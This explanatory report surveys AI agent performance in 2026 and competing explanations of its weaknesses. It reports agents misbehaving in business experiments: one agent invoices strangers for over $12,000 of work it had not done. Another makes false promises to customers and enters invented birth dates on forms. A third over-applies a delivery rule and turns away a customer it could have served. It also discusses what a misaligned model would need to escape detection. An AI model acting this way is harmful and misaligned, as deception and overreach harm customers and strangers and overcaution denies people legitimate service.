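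Studies that use different tasks and standards report very different success rates for AI. In an October 2025 study by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of real freelance projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). An MIT study used a nine-point scale on which 7 meant that the work was useful without edits. Models from late 2025 reached that level on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of scoring a "superior" 9 never exceeded 50% (Fortune, 2026). The MIT tasks could be done at least partly in text, while the freelance projects included product design and game development.

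*ORGWorld*, a more recent test, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and agents must follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The leading models are far ahead of most others at this kind of work, so a result for "AI agents" in general can be misleading.

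### Fifteen businesses that lost money

Running a business gives an agent a simple measure of success but little guidance on how to achieve it. On 30 November 2026, the research company Andon Labs let three models start five real businesses each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and a browser. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer could not get from a chatbot.

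All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The listed losses range from $18 to $503 and total $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away, including one who wanted to hire a Santa actor, even though the actor was available in time. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the agents were meant to work without it. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill.

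Claude Fable 5.2 did most of the selling. One of its two best businesses wrote energy reports for builders who needed permits, and the other printed funeral programmes at short notice. The funeral business took in $338 but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent, completing steps that the other models passed to a person. It also promised customers things it did not yet have and twice entered invented birth dates on forms, which Fable refused to do.

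Some of this behaviour fits weaknesses in the four abilities. Neon's promises resemble the overconfidence that other models showed before programming tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had trouble applying a general rule to a particular case. But the experiment wasn't designed to separate such causes, and a business can also fail because few people want its product.

The main weakness in the evidence is the lack of a human baseline. Andon Labs could have given 15 people the same money, tools, rules and 77 hours. Many of them would probably have lost money too, since a new business has to pay for advertising before anyone has heard of it. The agents' losses would look ordinary if people had typically lost between $100 and $250, but if several people had made a profit or found customers while spending much less, that would be clear evidence that the agents fell short. The comparison would also depend on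 who took part, because an experienced online advertiser would probably do better than a member of the public.

A rough comparison is possible for Claude Fable 5.2. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same clicks and the same average sale, its revenue would have been

$697.91 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642

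The model's losses and revenue imply that it spent about $1,711. At a typical human conversion rate, its five businesses would have come close to breaking even, if the extra orders cost little to fulfil. The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, since the typical rate presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers.

### When the first plan brings no customers

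Earlier business experiments give a closer view of what agents do after a plan fails. For *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent an existing phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The agent made several useful changes to the app's code, but then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue. The agent was skilled at the work that a computer could check, but had no good fallback when the obvious sales channels were closed to it.

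Switching to another method does not always help. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break. None of the agents earned any revenue.

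Poor memory can also look like poor judgement. An agent based on Google's Gemini began managing a café in Stockholm in April 2026. It arranged permits, suppliers and job advertisements, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they had left its context (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). A human manager who forgot an order might notice the boxes in the storeroom. By mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales, although some of the spending was on setting up.

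Agents do much better in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run an imaginary vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,515 on average. A simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of, and its customers follow rules that an agent can learn. The length of the run also contributes to the difference, because a year allows far more time to recover early costs than 77 hours.

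### How long can AI work without help?

AISI's account of current limitations draws on expert interviews, a workshop and a review of research. It lists difficulty with long tasks, messy environments and learning on the job, as well as unreliable answers, and all of these appear in the business experiments. It also lists a lack of original scientific insight, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that out of date, at least for mathematics. The account does not represent the full range of opinion, because most of the experts believed that further scaling of language models could be enough to automate most intellectual work.

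Some of its figures on long tasks are old too. AISI cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months, which would lead to month-long tasks by 2030. In METR's later data, that length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 16 hours for Mythos in April 2026, doubling roughly every five months. If that rate continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, in the second half of 2027.

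These lengths are how long the tasks take people, and a 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are only about a fifth as long, which would be around three hours for Mythos. Most of the tasks also involve software and have a clear test of success. A model that can finish a two-day programming task may still fail at an hour's work on a chart if nobody can specify the desired result in advance.

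Models can speed up work well before they can do it alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to cut the running time of a program that trains AI. Participants randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those assigned the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared the models only with each other, so it does not show how much either one helped compared with working without AI. The task also favours AI because a program's running time is easy to measure.

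Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure doesn't measure how much work those people did, since steering could mean a one-sentence correction or a long discussion of what the program should do. Some changes may also have involved people out of company habit rather than because the model would have failed.

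In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents. These findings are compatible with the models' poor results in Epoch's office, because a model can take over one task within a job without being able to do the whole job.

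In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They may also be harder for users to catch. Users can check a date by looking it up, but noticing that GPT-6 Astra had misinterpreted its own experiment required understanding how the experiment worked.

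### When weakness is the reason for safety

Judgements about the risks of AI depend partly on how long these weaknesses last. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained them.

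The four abilities help explain this reasoning. To cause a catastrophe on its own, a misaligned model would probably need to carry out a long plan in unfamiliar computer systems. It would have to notice when it had misunderstood them, judge which actions it could complete without being caught, and find another way when one failed. An agent that can't find a second sales channel in a day seems unlikely to manage this. But errors compound over a long plan, so even a moderate improvement in repairing them could greatly extend what an agent can do.

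Failures in office work are also weak evidence about some dangerous skills. A break-in to a computer system either works or fails, so cyberattacks are more like proofs than charts. A model could therefore become very good at them while still producing cluttered charts. One company's caution also can't keep a capability rare for long. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

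Better abilities would reduce some risks. An agent with better judgement might not send false invoices or delete the only copy of an experiment, since harm of this kind comes from incompetence as much as from bad aims. But the same improvement would make a model with bad aims more dangerous, so the overall effect on risk depends on whether alignment and safeguards also improve.

A safety argument based on limited capability needs new evidence for each new model. METR was assessing a claim about Anthropic's models as of July 2026, and by November the company's best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness had more than doubled.

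## Why do these weaknesses arise, and will they go away?

How long AI's weaknesses last depends on what causes them. If models lack suitable training data, developers can collect more. If the cause is the basic design of language models, larger models with the same design will keep failing in the same ways. Researchers have offered five main explanations, each with its own remedy.

| Proposed cause | Remedy it implies |
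|---|---|
| Training data leaves out human thinking | Record how people think and train models on the recordings |
| Developers train models on narrow, test-like tasks | Find a way of learning that generalises better |
| Language models have the wrong design | Build AI around models of the physical world or of cause and effect |
| Models have the abilities but do not always use them | Give the same models better memory, better tools and more computation |
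| Models need more scale and better training | Keep improving current methods |

Most failures fit several of these explanations, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different results.

### Missing records of human thought

Mineault and colleagues argue that most training data records what people wrote and did but not the thinking behind it, which they call "cognitive dark matter". A published proof, for example, shows the steps that worked but not the approaches the mathematician tried and dropped, or the moment when she noticed that something was wrong. In their view, AI improves quickly at abilities that training data and tests cover well, and slowly at the rest.

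They name six neglected abilities: metacognition, switching to a new approach, lifelong learning, social and common-sense reasoning, emotional intelligence, and abductive reasoning (forming a new explanation for puzzling observations). They also examined 37 tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used to present new models in late 2025. Only two, ARC-AGI-2 and a customer service simulation, clearly required abilities of this kind.

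The researchers want to collect three kinds of data from people doing tasks that need these abilities. Records of many people's choices would let psychologists build explicit models of how people decide, and those models could generate training examples. Eye-tracking and recordings of people thinking aloud would show which options they considered. Brain recordings would capture activity that never shows in behaviour. The researchers suggest a first milestone of about 500 hours of data, which could be collected while people play games such as chess or Diplomacy. Developers would then train ordinary language models on the data.

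The study of desktop agents by Hu and colleagues supports part of this explanation. A model became much better at recovering from mistakes when it was trained on examples of recovery, but not when it was trained on flawless work. But those examples came from AI agents, so the missing data did not have to come from humans.

If records of human thinking are essential, the neglected abilities should stay weak until developers train models on such records. Results on ARC-AGI-3, which requires players to work out unknown rules and drop wrong guesses, count against that prediction. Frontier models' scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. Brain recordings probably played no part, since Mineault and colleagues reported in August 2026 that large collections suited to such training did not yet exist. Reinforcement learning may have substituted for records of human thinking, because it trains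 models on their own written reasoning, including their mistakes. Mineault and colleagues accept that ordinary AI research might close the gap before neuroscience can help.

People's accounts of their own thinking can also mislead. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason. A model trained on such accounts would learn reasons that people made up afterwards. Training on eye-tracking data and brain recordings avoids this problem.

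### Practising for the test

In November 2025, Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests yet made strange mistakes in use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second bug, then fix that one by bringing back the first.

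Sutskever's main explanation starts with the choice of training tasks. Pre-training uses nearly all the text available, so developers have little to choose. For reinforcement learning, they have to invent tasks, and they take ideas from the tests used to evaluate models because they want good scores at release. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models resemble the first student, but with even more practice.

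Narrow practice would do less harm if the resulting skill spread to other tasks, but Sutskever thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One possible reason is that people have a good value function, which estimates the chance of eventual success from the current position. A teenager learning to drive can tell straight away that a turn went badly. Similarly, a problem-solver whose estimate drops from 60% to 20% after one step can tell at once that the step was probably a mistake. In basic reinforcement learning, the model gets no signal until it has finished, perhaps thousands of steps later, and a program has graded the answer. But Sutskever said that developers could get the same results without a value function, only more slowly, so he suspects a deeper difference, which he declined to identify.

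If he is right, models should improve fastest on the kinds of task that developers can turn into training exercises, and much more slowly on related work that is hard to score. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast that by the end of the year models would complete half of certain software tasks that take people years or decades. The forecast covered only work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. It expected models to reach 90% reliability on tasks that take people hours or days. Models also did better on the well-defined parts of Epoch's office tasks than on the parts that needed judgement.

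The same pattern would appear if clear goals made work easier, whatever the training. A better check is to train a model on one subject and test it on another. In the self-assessment study by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, training on science carried over well to mathematics, but training on mathematics helped much less with science.

The new mathematical proofs are harder to explain by cramming, because an open problem has no known answer to memorise. They may still rely on known techniques, which the student who practised for 10,000 hours would know best.

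Sutskever said that making models a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform everything. He later clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

### The wrong design

Yann LeCun thinks current AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build AI with a different approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that these models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026).

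His favourite evidence is the gap between exams and everyday skills. In the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report of the same event, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he points out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He grants that language models are strong at programming and mathematics, where the next step in a sequence is fairly predictable. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him as saying that outside those two fields, current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated.

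AMI Labs is developing a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, explain the design by pointing out that the physical world contains too much random detail for a system to predict every pixel. In a video of a windy street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, but the path of an approaching car is predictable and important.

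In a simple version, a network *E* turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. A second network, *F*, takes the list for the current frame and a planned action, and predicts the list for the next frame. Training reduces

prediction error = ‖*F*(*E*(current frame), action) − *E*(next frame)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. *E* can then ignore the leaves and keep the car. It could also produce the same list for every frame, which would bring the error to zero without teaching the system anything. Designers therefore add a further requirement that keeps the lists for different scenes different.

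LeCun's explanation predicts that language models will keep improving at mathematics and programming while physical tasks remain hard, which describes 2026 fairly well. The success of the robot model FLEX-π, which learned to predict how a scene would change, also suggests that such predictions are useful, though the work did not compare LeCun's design with others. But GPT-6 Astra wrote rules that correctly predicted unfamiliar games, so language models can build a predictive model of a new world, at least when that world is a small grid with exact feedback.

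His stronger claims have held up less well. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat his argument that errors grow exponentially with length in models that write one word at a time. With one fatal error in every 10,000 words, a text of 100,000 words would be right about 0.005% of the time. Like the earlier calculation for a hundred-step task, this assumes that a model never repairs an error. If that were true, OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, whose written version is 1,147 pages long, would be almost impossible unless fatal errors were extremely rare. World models also face the problem of accumulating errors.

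In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence. Frontier models now also learn from images and from the results of their own attempts, so their recent successes do not refute this claim, and the claim has little bearing on them.

In an essay for The Yale Review in June 2026, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that when people learn, they look for information, change things to see what happens, and care about the consequences, while language models learn by passively predicting text. She thinks their bizarre errors show that any world models they have are unlike ours.

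A model that learns in this way might often reach right answers through rules other than the intended ones. Mitchell and several co-authors tested this in a 2025 study by asking models to solve puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and state the rule behind each answer. Even when the answers were right, the best models' rules relied on superficial features considerably more often than people's did. When the puzzles were shown as images, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but could not apply it. Scores alone therefore overstated the models' understanding of puzzles given as text and understated it for puzzles shown as images.

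Those models came before the rapid gains of 2026. Mitchell's contrast also applies better to basic training than to agents, which can press a key to find out what it does. Agents still have no bodies, and nothing bad happens to them when they fail.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models, which explain why things happen, and combine familiar parts in new ways. They also understand from an early age how objects move and what other people want. One of its examples was the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network played it for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score,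 while the network would need retraining.

Results since then support the view that causal models matter but weaken the case for building them in. GPT-6 Astra's ability to write out how a new game works seems to have come from training. Lake's own later work with Baroni also weakens that case, because they trained a network with a standard design to recombine words.

Sutskever also doubts that built-in knowledge is the main reason people learn so well. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but our distant ancestors didn't write programs, and people still learn to program from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning. However, people may learn to program by reusing much older abilities, such as language and planning.

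### Abilities that models do not use

A model may already have an ability that ordinary use doesn't bring out. If so, developers should be able to get the model to use it without changing the weights or supplying any knowledge of the task.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, where software that kept a better record of each game raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, even though the software contained no information about the games. The improvement on the SCAN language test, from 16% to over 99%, is weaker evidence, because the researchers' prompt showed the model how to break down the commands.

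Reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems on a single try, but the original models solved more when both had many tries. Training had apparently made good solutions more likely without adding many new ones. However, the study used fairly small models, and other researchers have found that much longer training can produce solutions the original model never reaches.

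This remedy works less well for some weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google researchers' test of elementary tasks, more reasoning greatly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to maths questions but raised its score on image questions by only three points. Agents that learned exactly where they had gone wrong still failed to finish most of their tasks. In the chess case, Mineault and colleagues repeatedly gave Claude Code feedback meant to prompt a new strategy, but this did not work.

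These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. A new prompt or tool that works shows that the model had the ability, but when one fails, a different one might still work.

### Would more of the same be enough?

The main argument for current methods is that they have already removed many weaknesses. Most of the low scores of 2024 and 2025 have risen sharply, often within months, without a new basic design. Companies have made bold predictions based on this record. In January 2026, according to The Yale Review, Dario Amodei said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything that software engineers do. In October, people at Google still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

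Mitchell's essay gives examples of failed predictions. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. Mitchell argues that such forecasts rely too much on tests and treat a job as a collection of separate tasks.

Another argument, from the latest forecasts, is that AI now speeds up the research that improves AI. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), gives the main figures. An index that combines many test scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to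 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, responded within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A rough version of the calculation is

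1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

With METR's lowest and highest values, the same formula gives about 1.1 and 2.5, so the conclusion depends heavily on how one measures difficulty.

All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had changed little. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4%.

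The group used several methods, most of which extend recent trends, and the simpler ones gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The group has also overestimated the speed of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

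Other observers moved in the same direction, but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that notes could not replace real learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers. It could rise twice as fast while judgement, or recovery from a flawed plan, improved much more slowly. Mineault and colleagues found a sign of this in METR's data on long tasks. They describe the probability of completing a task of length *t* with a curve that can be written as

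success = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *t*₅₀)ᵏ)

where *t*₅₀ is the length of task that a system completes half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, *k* is 1. A lower *k* means that the risk falls as the work goes on, as it would if the system learned along the way or repaired its mistakes.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had a *k* of about 1. From GPT-4 onwards it was about 0.68, which the researchers attribute to much more extensive training after the basic stage. For people it was about 0.36, though this is a rough estimate, and differences in skill between people lower it. On a task ten times as long as *t*₅₀, the curve gives a success rate of 0.1% for a system with constant risk, 4% for current models and 20% for people. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, *t*₅₀ grew 240-fold but *k* hardly changed. Scale and better training made each step more reliable, but did not bring the way models' success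 rates fall on longer tasks any closer to the human pattern.

The forecasters could still be right, because their argument does not require current methods to be enough. AI researchers might discover the training method or design that is missing. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever noted that important ideas have often taken little computing power to test; for example, no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 processors. If the next idea takes similarly little, a large team of AI agents could try thousands of candidates.

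Somebody still has to choose sensible candidates and interpret the results. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for an important finding. If weaknesses like that limit the research AI can do, they may delay the discovery of ways to fix them, but they may hardly matter if simple automatic checks can catch such mistakes.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists too, whereas all these explanations treat human thinking as the more general kind. Evolution made people good at seeing, moving and planning because their survival depended on these skills, and they rarely notice how much they cannot do. On this view, people are bad at chess, and Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is good only compared with other people. Ordinary computer programs play far better than he does.

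Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast it learns a new skill. Sutskever similarly says that humans are not general intelligences in the usual sense, because they lack most knowledge and depend on learning as they go. He pictures superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

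Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If every sequence of digits is equally likely, for example, seeing 0, 1, 0, 1 gives no clue about the next digit. But real problems are not a random sample of possible ones. Objects fall in both kitchens and laboratories, and arithmetic works the same way in accounting and physics, so one system can do well at many tasks that share such patterns. The theorem does not show how wide a range of tasks one system can handle.

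Human specialisation could explain why robots struggle with housework that children find easy. But it is a poor explanation for AI's failures at designing charts or running a business, because evolution did not prepare people for those tasks.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Missing data and narrow practice can both contribute to the same weakness. If training text leaves out how people notice and correct mistakes, and reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer on test-like tasks, a model gets little training in recovering from mistakes. Unused abilities may also explain some weaknesses, since a model can lack one ability and fail to use another.

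Mineault and colleagues would train an ordinary network on richer data, while LeCun would build a system around a different kind of prediction. Researchers could compare the two designs by training both on the same recordings of people doing housework, then testing them in unfamiliar homes. If the ordinary network did as well as the new design, the data would have been the main problem.

Sutskever disagrees with the companies about whether current methods are enough, but he agrees with the forecasters that research could find what is missing. The claim that models have the abilities but don't use them conflicts with the other views only if it applies to every weakness, which the results on images already make unlikely.

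Different weaknesses probably have different causes. Poor memory during the ARC-AGI-3 games was largely a fault of the software around the model. Weak recovery from mistakes seems to be at least partly due to training data, since the right examples improved recovery. Fixing faulty vision probably requires changes to the model itself, because extra reasoning hardly helps. The evidence does not yet show whether poor physical skill comes from too little data or the wrong design.

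Weaknesses that a program can easily detect will probably disappear first, because developers can turn them into training tasks. Nearly all the explanations support this prediction, but they imply very different dates for when AI will master work that only an experienced person can judge. The forecasters' timetable implies that AI will master most of this work within a year or two, while Sutskever and LeCun expect AI to need a new idea first.
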